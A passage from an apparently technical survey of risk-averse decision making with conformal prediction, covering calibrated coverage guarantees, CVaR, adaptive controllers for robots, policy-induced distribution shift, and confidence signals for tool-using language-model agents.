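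The ideal sets depend on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. The paper's algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), therefore starts with a model's estimates. For each case and each coverage level, it finds the action that, by these estimates, reaches the highest utility with that probability. More coverage lowers this utility, by a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others. RAC adds a reward β for each unit of coverage and picks the level with the highest total for each case, so a higher β leads to larger sets. It then uses held-out cases to find the smallest β that gives the required coverage, with the usual conformal correction for the new case.

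The coverage guarantee holds for exchangeable cases even if the model's probabilities are wrong. A poor model only lowers the utility the agent can guarantee.

In the X-ray test, Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with an agent that maximized expected utility using calibrated forecasts. That agent had the highest average utility but took no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With α = 2%, RAC reduced that share to under 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%. RAC also had a higher average utility and higher guaranteed utilities than the max-min rule applied to three standard kinds of conformal set. In a test on film recommendations, RAC with α = 5% recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15%.

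These results depend partly on the choice of utilities. If failing to treat COVID-19 is much worse than its penalty in the table implies, that penalty should be larger, and an agent that maximizes expected utility would then order more tests too.

RAC's guarantee, like the coverage of a conformal region, is only an average over cases, so the failures could be concentrated among patients who receive one treatment. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a 95% guarantee for each action. This is harder to calibrate because changing the sets also changes which patients receive each action. The method works for a limited list of actions and may be more cautious than necessary.

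Both methods assume that the agent's action affects the utility but not the outcome, as when a diagnosis is the same whatever the doctor decides. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the original result by giving each action its own prediction set.

### What happens in the last 5%

Suppose the invoice agent is still 97% confident in the account number, and we now know that its confidence is calibrated. It can pay at once, which is worth 10 if the number is right and −1,000 if it is wrong, as before. It can also use a slower service that checks the account first, which is always worth 5.

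Paying at once has an expected utility of −20.3, so the slower service is clearly better. But the payment succeeds more than 95% of the time, so the value at risk of paying at once is 10 at the 95% level, and an agent that maximizes value at risk pays at once. So does an agent that follows the max-min rule, because a 95% prediction set needs to include only "the number is right". Both agents would make the same choice even if a wrong payment cost a million.

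At the 98% level, the value at risk of paying at once drops to −1,000, so the agent uses the slower service. This level can also cause the opposite mistake. If a wrong payment were still worth 4, paying at once would be worth 9.82 on average, but the agent would choose the slower service because its value of 5 is more than the value at risk of 4.

Value at risk also makes it hard to judge decisions one at a time. If two independent payments each have a 3% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 5.9%. At the 95% level, each payment is worth 10 on its own, but the two together are worth −990. An agent that approves payments separately would not notice that it had exceeded its limit.

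Conditional value at risk deals with both problems by averaging the utility over the worst α of cases. For α = 5%, the worst cases consist of the 3% in which the payment goes wrong and another 2% in which it succeeds. Their average is

(3 × (−1,000) + 2 × 10)/5 = −596,

so the agent uses the slower service. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists conditional value at risk among the coherent risk measures. One property of these measures is that combining two risks never makes the total worse than the sum of the parts.

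The −596 is also a worst-case expected utility. Simeone shows that conditional value at risk equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution that makes each outcome at most 1/α times as likely as the agent believes. Here 1/α is 20, so the calculation raises the chance of a wrong payment from 3% to 60%. This protects the agent if it greatly underestimates a risk, but not if it considers the outcome impossible.

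But conditional value at risk can be too cautious. Suppose the chance of a wrong payment is only 0.3%. Paying at once is then worth 6.97 on average, but −50.6 over the worst 5% of cases, so the agent still uses the slower service. A company that makes thousands of payments would give up an average of almost 2 per payment. The slower service may be worthwhile if a loss of 1,000 could bankrupt the company, but otherwise expected utility is the better guide.

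Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the prediction set but change the rule. If all the agent knows is that the set contains the truth with probability 1 − α, the worst possible expected loss of an action is

L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0),

where L_in and L_out are its largest losses inside and outside the set. If we measure losses relative to a successful payment, paying at once loses 0 inside the set and 1,010 outside it. With α = 5%, its worst expected loss is 50.5. The slower service loses only 5, so this rule picks it.

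Wang and Dobriban tested their method on the same X-ray data. With the original utilities, its worst-case results were close to RAC's. When they multiplied the penalty for severe mistakes by ten, RAC's results became much worse as α increased, but their method remained stable and made almost no critical mistakes. Its average loss was close to that of the agent that maximized expected utility. The method requires a limit on how bad an outcome outside the set can be, and a very high limit will make the agent choose the safest action almost every time.

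Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, calibrate conditional value at risk directly. Their policy minimizes the expected loss above a chosen threshold, and they use held-out data to determine which thresholds meet the target. In one test, an antenna aimed a beam at a user who was 3 degrees to one side or the other of the estimated direction. Once one side had a probability of 70%, a policy based on value at risk with α = 30% aimed entirely at that side. Their policy moved its aim gradually and still allowed for the other side.

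In a simulation of Munich, the target was an average loss of at most 0.25 over the worst 20% of cases. The value-at-risk policy missed the target in 53.4% of 500 trials, and the new policy met it every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the value-at-risk policy has a different objective, but it shows that limiting how often losses occur doesn't limit their size. The new policy used 12,000 calibration cases. Estimating the average of rare, large losses takes a lot of data, especially if α is small.

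### Calibrating the decision itself

A prediction set can be larger than a decision requires. In the pedestrian examples, someone walking away from the robot could enlarge the regions without being in danger. Conformal risk control, developed by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, can avoid this problem because it limits the expected loss from a decision instead of the probability of a prediction error.

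The engineer needs a setting λ that makes the agent more cautious as it increases, and a loss between 0 and 1. For a delivery robot, λ could be the distance it tries to keep from pedestrians, and the loss could be 1 if it comes within half a metre of anyone during a run and 0 otherwise. The engineer replays n recorded runs at each setting and chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

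The extra 1 is the largest possible loss on the new run. With 999 recorded runs and a limit of 2%, the robot can use a setting that leads to at most 19 close passes across those runs. If the loss is 1 whenever a prediction region misses the truth, this formula becomes ordinary conformal prediction.

*NL2RCtrl* (2026) states three conditions for the guarantee: the recorded and new runs must be exchangeable, a more cautious setting must never increase the loss in any run, and the most cautious setting must always meet the limit. To see why the method works, suppose the engineer also knew the new run's loss at every setting and chose the smallest λ that kept the average of all n + 1 losses at or below α. By exchangeability, the expected loss on the new run would then be at most α. The formula uses the largest possible loss for the new run, so the setting it gives is at least as cautious as this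 one. Since extra caution never increases the loss, the expected loss is still at most α.

The condition that caution never increases the loss can easily fail. For example, a robot that leaves one pedestrian more room may move closer to another. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the chosen setting is stable, meaning roughly that adding one case changes it little. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) studies this problem for settings that control how an agent chooses among actions.

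The engineer also has to know what would have happened at every setting, which usually requires a simulator. The extra 1 can make the robot more cautious than necessary. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) points out that the largest possible loss may be much smaller at cautious settings and uses this to improve the method.

### Adjusting caution while the robot runs

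If conditions keep changing, recorded runs may be a poor guide to new ones. Adaptive conformal inference, developed by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, adjusts prediction sets during use. It makes later sets larger when a set misses the true outcome and slightly smaller when a set contains it. The long-run share of misses approaches the target even if the data aren't exchangeable. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to help a simulated drone avoid a flying frisbee.

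Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of feedback directly to decisions. A higher λ now makes the agent bolder. After each step t, their controller changes λ according to

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where η is the step size, ε is the target for the average loss and ℓ_t is the loss just observed, between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 and ε = 5%, a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.095, and a step without loss raises it by 0.005. Nineteen steps without loss therefore cancel one full loss, which keeps the long-run average near one in 20.

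The guarantee requires a safe setting, λ_safe. Whenever λ stays at or below this value for K steps, the average loss over those steps must be no more than ε. Using K steps instead of one gives the robot time to slow down or change direction. The average loss after t steps is then at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

Adding up all the changes in λ proves this. The total loss can exceed its target of εt only by as much as λ has fallen, divided by η. But λ can't fall more than Kη below the safe value, because after K steps below it the losses are low enough for λ to stop falling. The proof doesn't depend on how people move or how good the predictions are, although the engineer has to know that a safe setting exists.

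Suppose λ starts 1 above the safe value, the step size is 0.1, K is 5 and the target is 5%. The bound on the average loss is 5% + 15/100 = 20% after 100 steps and 5% + 15/1,000 = 6.5% after 1,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the robot's behaviour change more abruptly.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the controller on a recorded video of pedestrians at Stanford University. A simulated robot had to cross the area while keeping an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. The table shows some of the results.

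| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference, η = 0.1 | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
| Decision controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Decision controller, η = 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m | 3.8 m |
| Decision controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
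| Always very cautious | Never arrives | No | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

With a large enough step size, the decision controller was faster and safer than adaptive conformal inference, which led to a collision at all three step sizes tested. A wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian could enlarge the prediction sets so much that the robot had to stop. The pedestrians were recorded and couldn't react to the robot, so some walked into it.

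Larger steps probably helped make the controller safe by letting the robot react quickly when someone came close. The average-distance target doesn't explain the safety, because every planner met it, including the one that ignored people. The results come from a single video with one starting point and one goal.

An average is a better target in another of the paper's tests, in which a robot picks items from a conveyor belt. If a dropped item costs little, the factory's operators care about the total number of failures, which the average measures. The controller changed the belt's speed to keep failed grasps to 5%. In 1,000 simulations, it met this limit on average and performed as well as a method that was given the right speed in advance.

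*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) combines the controller with a safety condition that limits how quickly a robot may approach people. Huriot and Sibai state that the method limits average loss and does not guarantee collision avoidance. The loss measures how much the condition differs from the one the robot would use with perfect predictions, and is negative when the condition is stricter.

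In one scene, the average loss was always within 0.014 of its target. For targets of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the robot was in collision for 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 video frames. Stricter targets generally reduced collisions, but not consistently. Even with perfect predictions and no adaptation, the robot was in collision for 13 frames because it didn't follow its planned speeds exactly.

### Losses that cannot be averaged away

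The 6.5% bound on average loss allows a total loss of 65 over 1,000 steps. That may be acceptable if a loss of 1 means a dropped item. But if it means a serious injury or the deletion of the only copy of a database, even one such loss is too many, although it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average.

The controller becomes more cautious only after a loss, which is too late if the loss is irreversible. It also becomes steadily bolder while there are no losses. In the example, 200 steps without loss raise λ by 1. If a disaster becomes likely above some unknown setting, a long safe period will bring the agent closer to that setting. A target of zero would prevent this if some setting produces no losses. Even then, the bound would allow a total loss of 15 before the controller reached that setting for good.

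*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a different objective for such cases. It multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, since the agent has to survive every step. For a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, the risk per step can be at most about one in 19,500. Conformal risk control would need roughly 19,500 recorded cases with no losses to certify a risk that low.

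Most guarantees for learning algorithms require only that the average shortfall, compared with a good policy, shrinks over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains why the total shortfall must shrink to zero when mistakes are irreversible. An average shortfall of 1% over 10,000 steps adds up to 100 losses. Plaut and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less often over time while its total shortfall approaches zero.

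Engineers can sometimes give the controller an earlier warning by counting near misses as losses. A delivery robot could count every pass within a metre of a pedestrian as a loss of 1, so it becomes more cautious before it hits anyone. This works only if near misses usually come before collisions and the robot can detect them. A payment to the wrong account may happen without any near miss first, so its risk needs a separate limit that the agent doesn't relax after a run of successes.

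## When the agent's actions change the errors it will meet

In most of the experiments described so far, the pedestrians' paths did not depend on the robot. But real people step back from a fast car and walk on in front of a slow one. If an engineer measures errors under one policy and uses them to set a margin, the margin changes the policy, the new policy changes how people walk, and the measured errors may no longer apply. Researchers call this policy-induced distribution shift. It breaks exchangeability, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds.

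Suppose a car keeps 2 m away from wherever it predicts a pedestrian will be. Pedestrians hardly react to it, and in 90% of runs they stay within 1 m of their predicted paths, so the engineer reduces the margin to 1 m. Because the car now passes closer, more people step aside or hurry, and the bound would have to be 1.2 m to cover 90% of runs. The 1 m bound was correct only for the policy that produced the data, which kept the 2 m margin.

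### Allowing for the next change of policy

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) deals with this by calculating, before each policy change, how much the change could increase the errors. The engineer starts with a radius known to be large enough for the first policy. The car plans around a circle of this radius and drives the same plan many times. Each run's score is its largest prediction error, and a high quantile q of these scores is a valid radius for the current policy. The method adds to q an allowance for the coming change, plans again with the new radius, and repeats.

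The guarantee has to hold for the particular runs the engineer collected, so the method uses a higher quantile than ordinary conformal prediction. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, it uses the 939th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 901st. It needs at least 150 runs per round to give a finite radius.

The allowance comes from a sensitivity bound. If no action in the new plan differs from the old one by more than some amount, the pedestrian's position at any time changes by at most β times that amount. The score can't rise by more than this either, so the new radius r′ must satisfy

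r′ ≥ q + β‖π(r′) − π(r)‖,

where r is the old radius, π(r) is the plan the car makes with radius r, and the double bars stand for the largest difference between the two plans' actions at any step. The idea comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which enlarges a bound so that it survives any change to the data up to a given size.

The new radius appears on both sides because the plan depends on it. The engineer can search for the smallest radius that works, running the planner for each candidate. A cheaper option is to assume that changing the radius by 1 m changes no action by more than L. With κ = βL, it is then enough that r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|. If q is no larger than the old radius, the smallest solution is

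r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In the example, r is 2 m and q is 1 m, so if κ is 0.25, the new radius is 1.2 m. Reducing the radius by 0.8 m could add 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 m to the errors, which is exactly the allowance. If q is larger than r, the radius has to grow to (q − κr)/(1 − κ). This works only if κ is below 1, because otherwise each metre added to the radius could add a metre or more to the errors.

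The radius settles if it approaches a value that exactly covers the errors it leads to. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the distance to this value by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is less than 1/3. But this worst case occurs when the radius has to grow. If the radius starts above its final value and there is no sampling error, it never falls below that value and the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), so it settles for any κ below 1.

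The safety guarantee applies in every round, even if the radius never settles. However, each round has its own 5% chance that an unlucky sample makes the radius invalid. Over 20 rounds these chances sum to 100%, so the union bound gives no assurance that all the radii were valid.

### The car and the quadcopters

In the first simulation, a car had to stay at least 0.8 units from a pedestrian for 50 steps. The pedestrian moved away faster when the car was closer, at a speed of about 0.06 at a distance of 4 and 0.5 at a distance of 1. By design, the predictor left out this reaction and predicted that the pedestrian would walk straight on. The target coverage was 90%, and each round had 1,000 runs.

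With the allowance, the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78. The car's plans improved on the planning objective, and coverage, the share of pedestrian paths that stayed within the radius, remained on target. Without the allowance, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds, probably because a large radius kept the car far away, so the pedestrian barely reacted and the next radius was much too small. Coverage recovered once the radius stabilised. Two methods that never updated their calibration used a radius of about 0.54. Their plans scored better still, but their coverage also fell almost to zero.

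In the second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others. The radius started at 8 m, and the first round gave a q of about 1.31 m. With κ set to 0.6, the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update the radius was about 1 m, and the total reward for progress towards the goal had risen from about 1.6 to 2.68. A κ of 0.6 is above the convergence theorem's limit of 1/3, but the weaker condition is enough when the radius shrinks from above, as it did here.

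This test doesn't show that the allowance was necessary, because every method compared was safe in 100% of runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves and so reacted little to changes in the first one's policy. The method also used the largest of five separate 90% bounds, which covers each quadcopter with 90% probability but doesn't guarantee the same probability for all five at once. Measured coverage still stayed above 90%.

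Errors in the robot's own dynamics model can cause the same circular problem, even when the robot is alone. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a position x must never fall below zero. The model predicts that an input u moves x at a rate of u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the predicted direction is wrong. The calibration runs use a constant negative input, which increases x, so every run is safe. These runs yield an error bound r.

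The engineer then adds r as a margin to a safety filter, which adjusts the controller's actions to keep the system safe. At x = 0, the filter requires an input of at least r. The model predicts that this input will increase x, but it actually pushes x below zero, and a larger margin makes x fall faster. The model's error for an input of r is 2r, twice the supposed bound. Calibration missed this error because no run included a positive input.

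### Recalibrating until the margin settles

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a simpler procedure that makes no allowance for the next change. The robot starts with no margin. It collects data, calculates a conformal margin, and adjusts its current margin most of the way to the new one. It repeats these steps until the margin stops changing much.

Their convergence proof also assumes that the feedback is limited in strength. One constant bounds how much the agents' trajectories can change when the margin changes, and another bounds how much the margin can change when the trajectories do. If the product of the two constants is below 1, the process converges to a single stable distribution of trajectories. The safety guarantee holds only for that distribution, so it doesn't cover the rounds before convergence.

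The simulations had two or three vehicles crossing paths. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used a margin, and that margin could miss the other vehicle's true position in up to 15% of predictions. In the three-vehicle test, all three used margins, and the limit was 10%. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Method | Missed, two vehicles | Success, two vehicles | Missed, three vehicles | Success, three vehicles |
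|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes causing deadlock, and far too optimistic with three. An engineer who ignores the shift therefore may not know whether the calibration will be too cautious or too optimistic.

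Binny and Dixit report success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods. This figure matches the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0% in the three-vehicle test, for the version that also retrained the predictor in each round. Without retraining, repeated calibration did not improve the success rate over a single calibration. Its margins also began to oscillate when Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point, so they may not have been converging.

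The rounds before convergence can be dangerous. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, 42.5% of runs ended in a collision when the vehicle used no margin. The first margin reduced this to zero, but the second was too small, and collisions rose to 6.5% before falling to 0.5% by the fourth. Such collisions are acceptable in a simulator, but on a road, starting with a large margin and reducing it would be safer.

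### Teams of robots

In a team, changing one robot's margin can alter the other robots' errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the allowance method to teams with several classes of robot, such as ground vehicles and drones. Each mission counts as a single calibration case for each class. If a class has five robots and one may exceed its margin, the mission's score for that class is the fourth smallest of the five errors. The robots calculate the margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer.

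The new margin for each class must be at least the measured quantile plus a sensitivity constant times the overall change in margins. If no set of margins meets this condition, the team returns to its original cautious margins. Unlike Binny and Dixit's procedure, this one guarantees coverage after every update.

In a simulation of six drones carrying a load together, the margins covered errors in the force each drone applied. After five rounds of 500 missions, coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, both above the 90% target. Both margins started at 1.5 newtons, but the light drones' margin fell to 0.16 while the heavy drones' fell only to 1.48.

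In another simulation, ground vehicles and drones moved in formation around obstacles. When Cherenson and Panagou set the sensitivity constants to zero, coverage fell below the target and more robots hit obstacles. Calibrating each robot separately also did not maintain the drones' coverage, because it did not account for changes in the other robots' margins.

### Who supplies the sensitivity constants

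Conformal prediction is appealing partly because it doesn't require a model of how people walk. The sensitivity bound brings back some of that requirement, because to calculate β, an engineer has to know how strongly a pedestrian's next position can depend on their current position and on what the car does.

Even modest values can make the bound useless. Suppose a plan has 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, so driving 1 m/s faster puts the car 5 m further ahead by the end. Suppose also that each metre of change in the car's position shifts the pedestrian's next position by at most 5 cm, and that an existing shift can grow by 5% per step. Then

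β = 0.05 × 5 × (1 + 1.05 + … + 1.05⁴⁹) ≈ 52,

and changing the car's speed by only 0.1 m/s would add 5.2 m to the radius. With 100 steps, β would be about 1,300.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that this bound grows exponentially with the length of the plan. They suggest running the system with several radii and using the steepest change observed. If the tests cover the range densely enough, this gives a valid bound at a known confidence level. A 5% chance of error in this estimate would reduce the overall confidence from 95% to 90%.

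The tests can easily miss a sudden reaction. If people step back only when a car comes within 1.5 m, tests at greater distances will show no reaction. A pedestrian may also switch from waiting to crossing after a tiny change in the car's speed, in which case no finite constant is large enough. The planner can also switch suddenly, from passing behind a pedestrian to passing in front. Searching for the radius directly removes the need for the planner's constant L, but still requires β.

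If the constant is too small, the guarantee fails by an unknown amount. In the earlier example, the engineer assumed κ was 0.25 and reduced the radius from 2 m to 1.2 m. If κ is really 0.5, the required radius could be as large as 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 m. The next round of calibration would probably reveal the mistake, but only after the car had driven with too small a radius.

Smaller steps give some protection. A reduction from 2 m to 1.9 m would be safe for any κ up to 9, since the change could add at most 0.9 m to the measured 1 m. But the engineer would need many more rounds, each with new data. Cherenson and Panagou derived their constants mathematically for the load-carrying drones and checked them in paired simulations. In the formation test, they simply set the constants to 9.4 for ground vehicles and 10.3 for drones, so each update could close less than a tenth of the gap between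 a margin and its measured quantile.

### Calibrating over whole environments

Another approach is to find a bound that holds for every policy. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) does this for a four-legged robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. A neural network draws boxes around the chairs, and its errors depend on where the robot is standing. If the engineer enlarges the boxes to account for errors measured along one set of routes, the robot will take different routes around the larger boxes, and the errors there may be worse.

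They therefore treat each room as one calibration case. In each of 400 rooms, they calculate how much the boxes must grow to enclose every chair from every position in a fixed set of sampled positions that the planner can use, including those the robot might never visit. The conformal bound on this amount then applies to all the sampled positions in a new room at once, so changing the route between them can't invalidate it.

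This makes the boxes much larger. For 85% confidence, the required margin was 0.73 m, compared with 0.02 m when the calibration averaged over positions. The robot can recover much of the lost space as it moves. If the bound holds, the enlarged boxes predicted for a chair from different positions all contain it, so the chair must be where those boxes overlap.

In 30 real room layouts, the robot was safe in 90% of trials. With the averaged calibration, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm the 85% guarantee, because the results are also compatible with a true safety rate below 80%.

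The method works only for obstacles that don't move. A chair stays where it is whatever the robot does, so an engineer can check every viewpoint in the same room. A pedestrian might have walked differently if the car had driven differently, and a recording shows only what happened under one policy. The engineer could instead look for a radius that covers people's reactions to every permitted policy, but that radius might be too large to use after the cautious first round of the iterative method.

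The engineer can also reweight old data if they know how likely the old and new policies are to take each action. If the new policy takes an action twice as often, past cases with that action count double. *Conformal Policy Control* uses reweighted data to choose the policy, whereas earlier methods only adjusted the prediction sets for a given policy. Reweighting can't provide evidence about actions the old policy never took, and errors in the estimated probabilities can reduce coverage.

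Controllers that adjust their caution while running don't need a sensitivity constant, but they limit only the long-run average of errors. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also has to assume that the robot can retreat to conditions where its errors are smaller, for example by slowing down.

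## What a language-model agent believes about tool outputs and its environment

A robot's tracker usually gives its uncertainty as a number, such as the variance of a pedestrian's position, though that number is sometimes wrong. A language-model agent mostly has text. When the invoice agent looks up a supplier, the search tool adds a line such as "account status: active" to the agent's context, the text the model reads before each action. The line has no probability and often no date. Twenty steps later it is unchanged, even if the supplier has since closed the account.

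*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides the state of such an agent's environment into two parts. One is the log of everything the agent, its user and its tools have written, which the agent can read in full. The other is the database behind the tools, which the agent can see only through tool calls. The agent's world model is what the language model infers about the database from the log. Lin and colleagues mention agents that keep an explicit belief instead of an ever-growing log, but these are exceptions. They also warn that an agent may save a doubtful guess in its memory and later read it back as a fact, unless it also saves how confident it was.

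### Where false beliefs come from

The invoice agent can form a false belief even if every tool works perfectly. The model may misread a correct record, or fill a gap with a guess based on its training data. It may also make the wrong tool call, for example by searching for a firm with a similar name and getting back accurate information about that firm instead. Lin and colleagues note that a plausible but incorrect argument in a tool call can still produce a result that looks valid.

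Other errors come from outside the model. A search may return irrelevant or contradictory results, a database may serve an old copy of a record, and an attacker may have planted false text in a document. A record that was correct when the agent read it may also be wrong by the time the agent acts on it.

These errors need different remedies. Rereading the record can correct a misreading, and comparing the search terms with the invoice can expose a wrong call. A stale record requires another source, and a change after the lookup requires a new lookup just before the payment. A single confidence score doesn't indicate which remedy the agent needs.

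### Signals from the model itself

Most methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty were designed for single questions. The one that takes the least computation uses token probabilities. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives the next digit of an account number only 40%, it also gives other digits substantial probability. But a low probability may only mean that the same message can be worded in several ways or, as Oh and colleagues point out, that several next actions are valid. These probabilities are also unavailable for many leading models.

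An engineer can ask any model to state its confidence as a number, but tools can distort that number. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared a small model's stated confidence with and without tools, on questions it got wrong in every setting. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% without tools, 90% when it could search the web, and 95% after training to use search. On a set of mathematics problems, access to a program that ran code lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 91%, and it fell to 89% after training.

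Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of feedback. Search results are noisy but can look like support for an answer, while code that fails to run is a clear sign of a mistake. Even with code, though, the model was nearly 90% confident in wrong answers.

Researchers have trained search agents to report their confidence more accurately. A common reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. A correct answer with 0% confidence then earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, so the model can avoid penalties by giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them. The researchers' reward instead gives every correct answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, with a larger penalty for more confident mistakes. This kind of training reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by up to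 68%.

A model that lacks a fact can also decline to answer, but leading models differ widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports results on AA-Omniscience, the testing firm's benchmark of factual knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but at its maximum effort setting it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

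Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, but the first guesses on 59% of the rest and the second on 4%. Then 72% of the answers the first model gives are right, compared with 97% for the second. An agent built on the first model is more likely to make up an account number when it should look one up.

Agreement among samples is another signal. An engineer can have the model answer the same question several times and measure how often the answers match, usually after grouping those with the same meaning. This can reveal guesses, because a model that is guessing a number may produce a different one each time. Actions are harder to compare than answers. Lin and colleagues note that two differently written database queries can return the same result, and that identical calls can return different results because the environment has changed.

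A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from the language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Probes take little enough compute to run at every step, and some can detect a wrong choice of tool before the agent calls it. But they require access to the model's internals, and Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict wrong actions in long tasks with tools.

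None of these signals can reveal that a record is stale if it looks like a current one. The model receives exactly the same text in both cases, so its token probabilities, stated confidence and activations are the same too. The model will probably copy the old account number with near-perfect confidence, because copying is easy. Ten samples based on the same record will agree with one another. Running the whole task again also repeats the lookup, which can expose random errors in the tool but not an old copy that it serves every time.

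An agent's model may not assign low probability to false tool outputs. Oh and colleagues tested a related idea on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. They used the agent's model to calculate the probability of each customer message, and the results differed greatly from the probabilities under the model that wrote the messages. Oh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict what users and tools will return.

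### How well these signals predict failure

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether methods designed for single answers can predict the success of whole tasks. Five models, most of them small, each attempted 478 tasks that required several rounds of tool use, 278 from τ²-bench and the rest from a benchmark of function calls. Bouchard and Chauhan tried to predict whether each model's first attempt at a task had succeeded, and ran each task three more times to measure agreement.

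The table shows the results as AUROC, the probability that a successful run gets a higher confidence score than a failed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Extra cost per task | Average AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement on actions | Three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
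| Agreement on the final message | Three runs and a small language model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement on the outcome, according to another model | Three runs and three model calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

These averages overstate how well the signals would work in practice, because they use the best version of each signal for each model and task type, which an engineer could identify only afterwards. Token probabilities were especially unreliable. They did worse than chance in 91 of 240 combinations of method, model and task type, partly because their performance depended heavily on how Bouchard and Chauhan combined the scores from different steps.

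The other signals also varied. One self-assessment method uses the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its run succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on function calls but only 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. Agreement on the outcome fell to 0.34 for a model that succeeded in only 11% of telecom tasks, because most comparisons were between two failures. Many differences between methods are uncertain, with typical margins of error of about 0.10.

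Larger models don't necessarily make the problem easier. Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks, and AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

Measuring agreement between runs also requires a simulated environment, because an agent can't pay a real invoice four times to check whether it does the same thing each time. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried keeping the history fixed and sampling only the next action, which an agent could do before acting. On airline tasks with one model, this gave an AUROC of at most 0.588. They did not try to measure uncertainty in the tool outputs.

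### Updating a belief with a tool output

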